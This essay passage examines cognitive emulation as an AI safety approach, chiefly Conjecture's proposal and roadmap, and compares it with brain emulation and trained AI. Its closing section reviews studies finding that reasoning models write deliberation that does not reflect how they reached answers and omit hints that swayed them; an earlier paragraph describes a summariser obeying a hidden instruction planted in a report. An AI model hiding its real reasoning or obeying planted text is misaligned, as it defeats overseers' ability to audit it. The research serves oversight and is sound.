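By the memo's formula, $500 million of average neuroscience spending would make AI arrive only about four days sooner. Flourish's investors presumably hope for a much larger speedup. They could be wrong, because the brain's algorithm may be too hard to find or no better than existing methods. But their investment shows that a company would be ready to use a good model of how the cortex learns if emulation researchers produced one.

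Flourish's existence could also make emulation research less harmful. If the company finds the important algorithms first, an emulation project can no longer reveal them. Critics accept this but point out that a serious emulation project might succeed where Flourish fails, and Flourish or another company could then use the results.

### Whether trained AI has made the spillover unimportant

Trained AI has improved very quickly with little recent help from neuroscience. Some supporters of emulation conclude that the spillover hardly matters, because AI companies will build superintelligence without it unless governments stop them. They also argue that a detailed copy of a brain might not reveal the brain's algorithms, since researchers can record every number inside a language model and still not understand how it works. But a company could enlarge and train a piece of emulated cortex without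 understanding it.

The spillover would still matter if brains can do something important that trained AI cannot. In December 2026, Byrnes still maintained that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Investors also seem to think the way AI learns can be improved. A laboratory founded in late 2025 raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). People learn from far less text than a language model does, so discovering how they do it could be very valuable.

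Critics see a dilemma for supporters of emulation. If a human emulation would have important abilities that trained AI lacks, its builders would have to implement those abilities in a computer, and other developers could then use them. If it would have no such abilities, there may be little reason to build one. The best reply is that an emulation might be worth having because people could trust it, even if it were no more capable than other AI. But this reply applies only to a faithful copy of a human mind, not to the partial or heavily trained emulations that would come first.

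Emulation research probably does little extra harm while AI companies continue at their present pace. That would change if other AI development were halted. Emulations are most likely to be useful during a halt, but a new learning algorithm would also be most dangerous then, because it might let someone build powerful AI with few enough chips to escape inspection. A government that exempted emulation research from the halt would be allowing scientists to look for such an algorithm.

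## What cognitive emulation is

Many of the difficulties described so far come from having to copy a physical brain. Cognitive emulation copies only the reasoning. Its builders would work out how people solve a certain kind of problem, then build software that follows the same steps, using whatever code or hardware suits each one.

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started in 2022, proposed cognitive emulation in February 2023 as a way to make AI safer. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) illustrates the aim with an AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company wanted to build a bounded system, one whose abilities people could predict and keep below a chosen limit. It was not trying to build an AI that reliably wants what people want, which it considered much harder. It shared few technical details about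 how to build a bounded system, because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. The proposal is therefore mostly a list of properties that such a system should have.

The phrase "cognitive emulation" predates Conjecture's use of it. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that worked on specialist problems using knowledge obtained from human experts. Slatter's *Cognitive emulation in expert system design* used the phrase for the strategy of modelling such a program on how the expert thinks. Few designers did this deliberately. MYCIN, a well-known medical program, was a technical success without this strategy, but the doctors it was meant for never adopted the program in their daily work. Slatter thought people might accept a program more readily if they could follow its reasoning. Conjecture also wants people to be able to follow a system's reasoning,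 but mainly for safety, and in systems that could do many kinds of work.

### The five elements of the proposal

Conjecture wants to emulate the logic of thought and ignore its physical machinery. In the notation used earlier, a brain's state changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). For a whole-brain emulation, x describes neurons and synapses. For a cognitive emulation, x would describe the state of someone's reasoning, such as their goal, the facts they have noticed and the options they are considering, and f would take them from one step to the next. The software has to follow f, but a neural network, an ordinary program or a mixture of the two can do the work. (Nobody has written down f for human thought in general.)

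This only works if people can safely ignore what happens inside each step. Programmers call a description that hides the details an abstraction, and they say it leaks when the hidden details affect the result anyway. Suppose a language model carries out the step "summarise this report", which everyone treats as turning a long text into a short one. If the report contains a hidden line telling its reader to praise the company that wrote it, and the model obeys, the abstraction has leaked. A step that doesn't leak has scale separation, because its users can replace everything inside it with a short rule.

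Conjecture accepts that some steps will leak, but wants builders to mark where this could happen. Its example is the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe use of memory. A programmer can lift some restrictions only inside a section labelled "unsafe", so anyone tracing a memory error knows where to look first.

The company also wants as few black boxes as possible. It calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and counts most machine learning and much of human intuition as Magic. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview, Leahy guesses that reproducing intuition in a form people can understand would take about 50 years of research. He would use language models for intuition instead. A cognitive emulation would be a system of many parts, some of them neural networks, with the black boxes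 kept small and labelled, and people would trust it because they could see how it worked. A brain emulation would be one enormous black box, so their trust would rest on the copying process and the person copied.

Leahy thinks the rest can be explicit because engineers already work this way. Nobody understands all of a modern computer, but thousands of people had to explain their parts of it to one another in words and diagrams, so a chain of explanations runs from the transistors to the operating system. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that scientists often reach an idea by an intuitive leap and build the argument for it afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He wants to copy the reasoning that people share with each other, more than whatever goes on inside one person's head.

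Builders who know what every part of a system does should be able to predict what the whole system can do and limit it to those abilities. Developers of trained AI often can't do this. Conjecture points out that people discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, an early large language model, long after its release.

The limit Conjecture has in mind is roughly the human range. Societies have long experience of what people can do and how they go wrong, and have built laws and institutions around it. The company claims that others can usually cope with the damage people do, not that people are inherently safe. The range is approximate because Leahy expects a cognitive emulation to outdo people simply by never sleeping. He prefers to define it as a system that "solves problems the way humans solve them" rather than one that is no smarter than a human.

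Finally, users should be able to point the system at different tasks. People are fairly good at taking on arbitrary goals. Speedrunners put huge effort into finishing video games as fast as possible, and employees do work they would never have chosen for themselves. A cognitive emulation should be as flexible without having purposes of its own. Leahy says it would be neither an agent nor a person, and that a human user would have to supply the will to act.

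### The replacement test

Conjecture offers a test for whether a system qualifies as a cognitive emulation. If cognitive emulations replace the people in any procedure, the procedure should still work, and its behaviour should not change drastically. The company says this test can distinguish a real cognitive emulation from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

Suppose a clerk compares each invoice with the original order, asks the supplier about any differences, and sends large payments to a manager for approval. A cognitive emulation doing her job should query the same invoices for reasons she would recognise, and ask for help when something confuses it. A network trained on her past decisions might agree with her on 99 invoices out of 100 because it has learned that one big supplier's invoices are always correct, and it would then approve that supplier's first fraudulent invoice.

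Procedures also depend on facts that nobody wrote down. If the clerk handles 50 invoices a day, the manager has time to check the large ones properly. A replacement that handled 50,000 a day could make every decision as the clerk would and still leave the manager too little time for those checks.

Nobody can try every case, so an imitation might pass this test for a long time. Leahy therefore also wants each result to come with a record of the reasoning that produced it, in which a user can select any step and see what fact or inference supports it. A language model's account of its own reasoning is not enough because, as Leahy notes, if you delete it and ask again, you may get a completely different one. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the reasoning models write out before answering is often unfaithful, meaning that it does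 not reflect how they reached the answer. One way to check a record is to change an important step. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the system probably did not reach it through the recorded reasoning.

### Choosing a chess move in three ways

In one possible chess position, Black's king is on its back row, shut in by its own pawns, and only a rook guards that row. White's queen and rook stand one behind the other on an open column. White can move the queen to the back row, giving check. Black's only way out is to capture the queen with the rook. White's rook then captures that rook, which is checkmate.

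An emulated grandmaster would find this move the same way the living one does. Her virtual eyes would send signals to a model of her visual cortex, activity would spread through billions of model neurons, and a few seconds later her hand would move the queen. Operators could read the voltage of every neuron without learning why she chose the move. They could ask her, and she would probably give a good answer, although people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. She would also have her memories of other games, her nervousness, and perhaps wishes unrelated to chess.

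A network trained end to end learns to go from position to move without intermediate steps specified by a person. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, uses such a network to rate possible moves and a search program to look ahead from the most promising ones. It would find the queen sacrifice easily. The search would show how the move leads to checkmate, but the basis for the network's rating would be spread across millions of unlabelled numbers. It might involve the idea of a guarded row, or a pattern that players have no name for.

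Conjecture has not published a chess program built on its principles. One might work like this:

1. An ordinary program checks for features that players look for, and reports that the king is shut in and that one rook guards the back row.
2. A small network trained on human games suggests three or four moves worth considering. The record marks it as a black box.
3. Another program recognises the queen move as a trick that chess books teach, which is to draw away the only defender.
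4. A short search, no wider than a person could manage, plays out the suggested moves and confirms the checkmate.
5. The system plays the move and stores the reasons for it.

If a black bishop had also been guarding the back row and the program had missed it, a coach could find the error in step 1 and correct it.

To count as a cognitive emulation, a system would have to reason like a human as well as be understandable. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on rules that people had written, and engineers could in principle explain its choices. But it examined about 200 million positions a second, and no human chooses moves that way.

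Step 2 is awkward because strong players often see a good move before they can say why it is good, and they may not look much further ahead than weaker players do. If most of their skill lies in seeing good moves at first glance, most of the emulation's skill will lie in its black box. The emulation will then be rather like AlphaZero, in which a network proposes moves and a search checks them.

### What leaves the scope and what stays

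| | Whole-brain emulation | Cognitive emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a brain and recording its activity | Needed | Left out |
| Neurons, synapses and their chemistry | Copied | Left out |
| Plasticity rules | Needed if the copy is to learn | Left out, so learning needs another method |
| One person's memories and identity | Copied, if the aim is an individual | Left out |
| Emotions and desires | Copied with everything else | Mostly left out, on Conjecture's view |
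| Methods of reasoning | Appear by themselves if the copy is good | Kept, and written out in steps |
| Knowledge of a subject | Comes with the brain | Kept, and supplied by the builders |
| Intuition | Comes with the brain | Kept, mostly as labelled black boxes |

The question of whether the person scanned has survived also drops out, because nobody is scanned.

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes the remaining work as roughly whatever one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. A more ambitious target is mathematicians' proof techniques, many of which researchers pass on by word of mouth. Leahy and Alfour would like to write such methods down precisely enough for software to reuse them. They also discuss systems that store what they learn as short programs, which people could read and edit. These systems could keep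 learning without any plasticity rules.

Removing emotions and desires is the most debatable of these cuts. Conjecture thinks they are mostly incidental to human reasoning, and that builders can largely separate them from it. But the company also acknowledges that laws and institutions assume people are limited by emotion, culture and self-preservation, as well as by ability. The clerk might refuse to approve a fraudulent invoice because she was ashamed to, or afraid of prison. Software without shame or fear would fail the replacement test unless someone had thought in advance to give it an explicit rule to refuse.

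### How it differs from similar approaches

#### Simplified and brain-inspired models

A low-fidelity brain emulation starts with a real brain and omits detail, for instance by averaging over groups of neurons. Moving to a coarser level of the 2008 roadmap in this way does not produce a cognitive emulation, because averaging neurons does not reveal the steps of anyone's reasoning. The result is a simpler black box that may no longer resemble the person.

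Brain-inspired AI borrows ideas from brains without copying a particular one. Flourish, for example, is searching for the cortex's algorithm. If it succeeds, its AI might learn as a brain does and still reach conclusions nobody can follow. Some early readers thought Conjecture was proposing something similar, but the company says it has no interest in simulating neurons. A cognitive emulation could include a brain-inspired part, but would have to treat it as a black box until someone could explain it.

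#### Models trained to imitate people

Imitation is easier to confuse with cognitive emulation, and chess is again a clear example. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the strongest chess program, Stockfish, plays very differently from amateurs. A family of programs called Maia is designed to play as people do. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) explains that the original Maia has AlphaZero's architecture but learned only from human games and does no searching. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that Maia's successor, Maia-2, also takes account of the players' ratings and is designed to match people at each level, including their mistakes.

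*Chessformer* (2026), which introduces Maia-3, calls this "human emulation" and measures it by how often the model predicts the move a person played. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. But a correct prediction does not show that the model reached the move through the player's reasoning, so Maia is a simulation of human play.

Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they match in outputs alone. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems strongly equivalent only if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. A cognitive emulation falls between the two, since it should follow the same steps as a person but can carry them out with different basic operations.

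Researchers trained Centaur, a language model, on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, which shows how far weak equivalence can go. However, Richardson and colleagues report that it often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it almost certainly doesn't use the instructions as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about one of the tasks without training them on it, and some fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. A good fit to human choices is therefore weak evidence of human-like reasoning.

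#### Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures

Cognitive architectures are the approach most closely related to cognitive emulation. They go back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the ability to manipulate symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) calls this claim the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon modelled human problem-solving with production rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". In chess, a rule might be "if one piece guards the king's row, look for a way to lure it away".

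ACT-R and Soar both use such rules. ACT-R's builders mainly want to explain human thinking, so the program also predicts how long people take and what mistakes they make. Soar has been used more widely to build working agents. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025), by one of Soar's creators, describes it as an architecture for integrated minds. Conjecture does not need to predict human reaction times, and it will use a trained network wherever it cannot write down the rules. A version of Soar that used a language model for intuitive judgments would be hard to distinguish from a cognitive emulation, provided its builders kept track of the black boxes and limited what the system could do.

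#### Schemes that split up tasks

Ought, a research organisation that Conjecture names as a forerunner, experimented with breaking hard questions into pieces small enough for someone to answer without seeing the rest. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, has proposed dividing the work of a powerful AI among many limited services. In one version, some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people decide which to carry out.

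These schemes specify who does each part of a task, but not how they reason while doing it. In Drexler's scheme, a service could be an opaque network with superhuman skill at its job. Conjecture would want that network broken down further, or at least labelled and limited to human-level work. Ought's approach is closer to Conjecture's, because a person could in principle do every piece.

### Where the boundaries blur

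Many AI agents already resemble Conjecture's description. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, ran the language model GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself subgoals, search the web and store what it found. In his 2023 interview, Leahy said AutoGPT was still too primitive to be very dangerous, but he expected later systems of its kind to be. He also compared how it works to how a person solves a problem. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* suggests that a cognitive emulation might look similar, since it too would consist of language models and other modules passing readable messages.

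Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) distinguishes cognitive emulation from other approaches by listing what the company avoids: ever-larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and training a whole system end to end to pursue a goal. Most of these are matters of degree. An engineer could also turn a cognitive emulation into an autonomous agent by putting it in a loop like AutoGPT's.

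Ordinary office software is at the other extreme. *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) describes Conjecture's method as breaking tasks into simple building blocks, having hybrids of language models and conventional code perform each one reliably, and combining them. A system that carries out ten written instructions in order is useful and easy to check. But it emulates human reasoning only if people solve the problem in those ten steps, and a company selling reliable automation has little reason to find out whether they do.

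What counts as cognitive emulation depends on how closely a system's steps must match a person's. Da Pelo and colleagues recall a joke by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a colleague that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. If the steps did not have to match, any program that gives the right answers would count. Conjecture has not said exactly where between these extremes its systems should fall. Playing chess for human reasons could mean considering the same moves in the same order as a person, using the same concepts, or giving reasons that a person would accept. The last is by far the easiest to achieve, but the least useful for predicting what the system will do next.

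Builders must also decide whose reasoning to copy. Slatter pointed out that experts in the same field think differently, and that averaging their methods produces nothing very meaningful. People also forget things and handle probability badly, so he recommended copying human thinking selectively. Leahy likewise leaves out sleep and emotional problems. But every weakness that builders remove takes the system further from the human range, which Conjecture was relying on to keep it bounded.

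## Whether cognitive emulation is easier to build

Someone building a cognitive emulation doesn't have to scan a brain, so they avoid most of the expense of whole-brain emulation. But they need to know how people think, which someone copying a brain could mostly ignore.

### What happens to each obstacle

A cognitive emulation doesn't require a brain scan, which for a human could take thousands of microscopes running for ten years. Its builders also don't have to find missing synaptic values, such as whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. But they face a similar search at a higher level, where they have to find out things like what an accountant does when two figures don't match.

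Computing would be a minor cost for a cognitive emulation. A brain emulation would need about 20,000 chips, but by the same estimates a copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16, which cost $16 to $32 an hour. A cognitive emulation that used one such model for its intuitive steps and ordinary code for the rest would cost little more to run. Conjecture planned to train models for specific tasks and use language models sparingly for safety and predictability, which might also lower the cost. The emulation could also run much faster than a person, since it would not need thousands of chips to exchange spikes every tenth of a millisecond.

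Learning is still a problem because builders who retrained the neural networks inside a cognitive emulation could not fully predict what else would change. They could instead store new methods as short programs, but this would work better for a procedure than for the sense a clerk develops, over a year in the job, of which suppliers inflate their bills.

Validation gets easier in some ways, because the expert being emulated is still alive. Builders can give her and the system the same new problems, ask her to think aloud, and change one fact in a problem to see whether both change their answers. But nobody can directly observe a step of reasoning the way instruments can measure a neuron's firing. Suppose a shopper reads four experts' ratings of two kettles, and one of the experts is usually right. She might count the favourable ratings, or she might follow the best expert and ignore the rest.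 Both methods lead to the same kettle unless the best expert disagrees with the majority, so her past purchases may not show which method she uses, and she may not know herself.

### The need for a theory of thought

The new obstacle is that builders must understand a step of reasoning before they can write it down. They can start without a complete theory of intelligence, though, because a system that checks invoices requires only a theory of checking invoices. This makes cognitive emulation much easier to begin than whole-brain emulation. An incomplete copy of a brain may be useless, but a cognitive emulation could earn money once it can do a single task.

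Cognitive emulation may not be easier to finish than whole-brain emulation. A faithful copy of a brain could do everything the original could, but the builders of a cognitive emulation would have to study each task they wanted it to do. Engineers who built expert systems in the 1980s ran into this problem. They spent months interviewing specialists, who often could not explain what they did.

The amount of work needed to build a cognitive emulation depends on how many steps different tasks share. Accountants, doctors and mechanics all notice when two facts conflict, and a builder who worked out how people do that could reuse the result. If a few hundred such steps covered most skilled work, a large company could probably write them all. If it took millions, the builders couldn't write them by hand and would have to learn them from data.

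### Learning human thought from data

#### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to learn human thinking from behaviour is Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and the choices of about 60,000 participants. They then took an existing language model, Llama 3.1, added new parameters equal to 0.15 percent of its original 70 billion, and trained only the new ones to predict what each participant chose next. Training took about five days on one chip.

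The team kept back some of the participants for testing. They measured error by the negative log-likelihood L, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually chose. A simple formula turns it back into a typical probability:

typical probability = e^(−L)

Centaur's average L was 0.44, so it typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64 percent. Models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56, or 57 percent. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or 56 percent. Centaur also did well when the team changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a task that had always had two.

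These are good predictions, but Llama nearly matched the specialists' theories without any training aimed at human choices. Critics have also found signs that Centaur does not work as people do. It succeeded without the instructions, as described earlier, and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. A model that reproduced the process of human memory should have a similar limit. However, Binz and colleagues found that the extra training made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans. This is only weak evidence of a shared process, because two systems can represent similar information and use it differently.

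Centaur may be more useful to cognitive emulation as a tool for finding theories. In one of the experiments, people chose between two products that several experts had rated, like the shopper with the kettles. The team used another language model to describe in words how people chose. In its description, people counted favourable ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. This rule predicted choices less well than Centaur did, so the team looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly and found that people had often followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule, still readable by anyone, gave weight to both the best expert and the majority and fitted about as well as Centaur.

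A builder could use this method to discover how much a written theory leaves out, and where. But the task was simple, with two options and a handful of ratings, and nobody has used the method to write down how a lawyer reads a contract. Two readable rules might also fit the same choices equally well.

#### Stanford's digital brain

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, the "digital twin" described earlier, plans to learn from brain activity as well as behaviour. It would record each participant for about 140 hours on average. The Transmitter reports that the recording will take five years and that private donors are paying, though Stanford would not disclose how much. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

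The researchers will use two kinds of scanner to offset the weaknesses of each. A powerful MRI machine can locate brain activity to within about a millimetre but tracks it slowly. A wearable helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons can track changes millisecond by millisecond, but is poor at locating them. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will then test whether its AI model can predict results left out of its training data, and whether it does so better than simpler models.

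A model could pass these tests by predicting outputs alone. But Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis, that a model trained to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will also get finer details right, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain could measure. If so, fitting the outputs closely enough would reveal much of the process.

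Earlier work on mice gives this idea some support. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an AI model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts how neurons respond to images. The model learned from 900 minutes of recordings and could also predict the neurons' types and locations (Neuroscience News, *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*). However, it predicted the responses of individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, so the human scans will blur together thousands of cells that may be doing different things.

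According to Chan, Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, wants a model that can show where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. Trying those interventions, like the ones on worm neurons described earlier, would be a much better test of whether the model reproduces the process. Even a model that passed would not be a cognitive emulation, because it would predict brain activity without setting out anyone's reasoning in readable steps.

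### What Conjecture built

Conjecture mostly worked on the opposite approach, writing the steps explicitly. By July 2023, five months after its first proposal, it was describing libraries of "AI macros", reusable routines that each do a piece of human-level work. A person would stay in charge, and the system would build a new module whenever a task needed one. The company planned to start with ordinary business workflows and use the results to tackle harder ones.

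By December 2024, this had become a roadmap with five phases. Leahy and Alfour write that poor infrastructure had slowed their researchers more than a shortage of ideas had, so the first phase was a platform called Tactics. A user could ask a language model for something in one line of code (their example is a random fluffy mammal) and use the answer in the next. Tactics handled the database, logins and servers.

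The second phase was a new programming language, CTAC, partway between ordinary code and written instructions to a language model. It was inspired by Ltac, a language for directing the proof checker Coq. Ltac has a command that tries a step and undoes its effects if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI, such as one that would inspect a program's recent activity and pause it for a person to check if something looked wrong. They called CTAC an early proof of concept that was far from complete.

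In the third phase, Conjecture planned to combine many small programs without losing track of what the whole could do. Its main example was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. People can read these programs, but the collection soon became untidy. Voyager wrote sensible programs for making a chest and mining coal, then wrote one for safely catching five fish and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal ore. A good programmer would write one fishing program and let the user choose the number of fish. Conjecture had built tools for tracing and debugging such systems, but most were not ready for release.

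The fourth phase concerned abilities that do not fit well into short programs, such as writing in a certain style. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach a model one thing at a time, check what it had concluded from each lesson, and undo any lesson that had unintended effects. They would have preferred to start with an "Empty Language Model" that had learned general patterns but no facts, but building one was too expensive. They instead worked on adding knowledge to existing models, even though nobody knows everything those models already contain. They reported significant progress but gave no measurements.

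Cognitive emulation was the roadmap's fifth phase. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on it, but they left their account of what human cognition is, and how to reproduce it, for "another day". The roadmap therefore gives more detail about software engineering than about the theory of thought.

In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as US Executive Director of the nonprofit, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, and says he focuses on policy. The 2024 roadmap had offered the public Tactics and an early version of CTAC, but no finished cognitive emulation and no comparison with a trained model. Small companies close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence that cognitive emulation cannot work, but it does leave the idea without a convincing demonstration.

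### Whether the attempt came too late

Several people who commented on the 2023 proposal expected it to fail. One thought a cognitive emulation would be harder to build than any other kind of AGI, because it resembled what researchers had tried without success before they turned to trained networks. Researchers had spent decades writing rules for translation, speech recognition and vision, but trained networks came to work better in all three. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this the "bitter lesson" in 2019. He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first, but methods that can use more computing power eventually work better.

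Another commenter said they would have liked the project much more if it had begun seven years earlier. Someone replied that a rival to the public Human Genome Project started about seven years after it, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. But that rival had a fast method that worked, and Conjecture was still looking for one.

The best reply to the historical argument is that language models can now handle the parts of a task that defeated the old systems. An expert system for invoices might have failed on a badly worded letter, or on a supplier who wrote "unit" and meant a pallet. A language model can handle many such cases, so the builders only have to write the overall method. This improves on the systems of the 1980s, but it makes the builders dependent on trained AI. Each time a better model came out, they would also be tempted to replace several explicit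 steps with a single request to it, and the system would gradually become a black box.

A language model could also write the explicit steps, as one did in Voyager. This would greatly reduce the work of covering thousands of tasks, and people could still inspect the programs. But a readable program can solve a problem in a way no person would. The programs would be valuable as understandable software, but they would emulate human reasoning only if someone checked their steps against what people do.

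### How errors add up

Dividing a task into steps also creates more places for it to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, each step is right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Then:

P(success) = pⁿ

If a task has 20 steps and each is done correctly 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would have to be done correctly about 99.95 percent of the time.

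Checking between steps helps a great deal. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct result and catches a share c of the wrong ones, and the system repeats any rejected step until the result passes. The probability that an accepted step is right becomes:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The table shows how often all 20 steps then succeed.

| Each step right | No checking | Checker catches 50% of errors | Checker catches 90% of errors |
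|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |

Checking every step is much more efficient than checking only the final answer. Suppose a system gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 percent of the time. With perfect checks after every step, it would repeat only about one step per task, for a total of about 21. With a perfect check of the final answer alone, it would have to run the whole task 2.8 times on average, or 56 steps, to get one correct answer.

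The calculation assumes that each retry of a step has an independent chance of being right. But a language model that misreads an ambiguous clause in a contract may misread it the same way every time, and a second copy of the model may approve the mistake. The system would then have to ask a person instead of retrying. If it asked after every rejection, with steps that are right 95 percent of the time and the better checker, it would interrupt someone at least once in about 60 percent of tasks.

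Trained AI can also use checks between steps. A coding agent, for example, can test each piece of a program before writing the next. But the builders of a cognitive emulation define its steps in advance, so they can design a check for each one and more easily tell where a failure began.

### Competing with trained AI

Cognitive emulation has the best chance of competing in work where customers need to see the reasons for a decision, or where a fixed procedure covers nearly every case. A bank might pay extra for a system that can show exactly why it refused a loan. Once someone has written a routine procedure as code, running it may also cost less than having a large model work it out each time.

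On new or varied work, trained AI has a large lead, and its developers do not first have to write down how a person would do each task. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of office task and a team needs three months to work out how people do each one. A large industry could cover them all in five years with fifty teams, but trained AI would have had another five years to improve.

In 2023, a commenter asked whether Conjecture expected its systems to compete with end-to-end trained models, or was counting on lawmakers to ban the alternatives. Conjecture accepted that its systems would be less powerful than the superintelligence other companies were pursuing, and regarded this limit as the purpose of the design. Leahy and Alfour later wrote that their whole roadmap assumed people would choose not to go straight to superintelligence.

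## How cognitive emulation changes the risks

People would trust a brain emulation because of the process that made it, and a cognitive emulation because they could inspect its design. Conjecture drew this contrast in a footnote to its 2023 proposal.

Suppose a hospital wants an emulated pharmacist to check prescriptions. If the system is a brain emulation, the hospital will ask how good the scan was, which fidelity tests the copy passed, and what sort of person the pharmacist is. If it is a cognitive emulation, the hospital will ask for a list of its steps, including how it looks up drug interactions, which steps are black boxes, and what happens when two records conflict. An inspector could then notice a missing step before it harmed a patient. But a cognitive emulation has only what its builders thought to include, so it may lack common sense that a faithful copy of a good pharmacist would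 have without anyone writing it down.

The argument that cognitive emulation would be safe has five premises:

1. People can understand what each part of the system does.
2. Understanding the parts lets them predict and limit what the whole can do.
3. Society can handle systems with roughly human abilities.
4. Builders can leave out emotions and values without making the system more dangerous.
5. Users and competitors respect the limits.

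None of these depends on a brain scan or on anyone's character, so worries such as an emulated person's values drifting over time mostly disappear, though other worries replace them.

### Whether people can understand the parts

Programmers with enough time can understand ordinary code. The language models that would handle the intuitive steps are much harder to understand. They develop their own strategies during training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this chain of thought could help builders explain them, but as noted earlier it is often unfaithful. Recent experiments show more precisely where it fails.

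Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They tried three ways of predicting the final answer from each point in the written reasoning. A small trained program, called a probe, read the model's internal activity. A prompt interrupted the model and made it answer at once. A separate language model read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interruption often revealed the final answer almost from the start, long before the separate model could predict it from the text. In these cases, the models had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing what looked like deliberation.

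The mismatch was smaller on hard science questions. The researchers measured it by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy improved as the text grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and only 0.012 on the science questions, so its text kept pace with its internal state when the questions required written working. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227. Harder questions therefore reduce the mismatch, but they do not guarantee that the text accurately reflects the model's internal state.

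Even when the written reasoning does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by letting a model continue many times from just before the step and many times from just after it:

importance = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, without it)

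In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to consider whether it had made a mistake, and the two checks look equally important in the written reasoning. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second found a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised that chance from about 52 percent to 94 percent.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. A judge trained for this task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right. Most of these tests used small models and mathematics problems, so the figures may not hold for the best current systems. Still, an auditor who reads the record of a correct decision should not assume that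 the seemingly decisive steps were the ones that mattered.

Models can also fail to mention something that influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases, across 12 models, in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning text but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent it was mentioned in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

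One possible remedy is to check a model's stated reasoning against its computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that ideas move through a network's layers differently depending on whether its stated reasoning is faithful. A reliable detector of unfaithful reasoning would let builders check a black-box model without fully understanding it.

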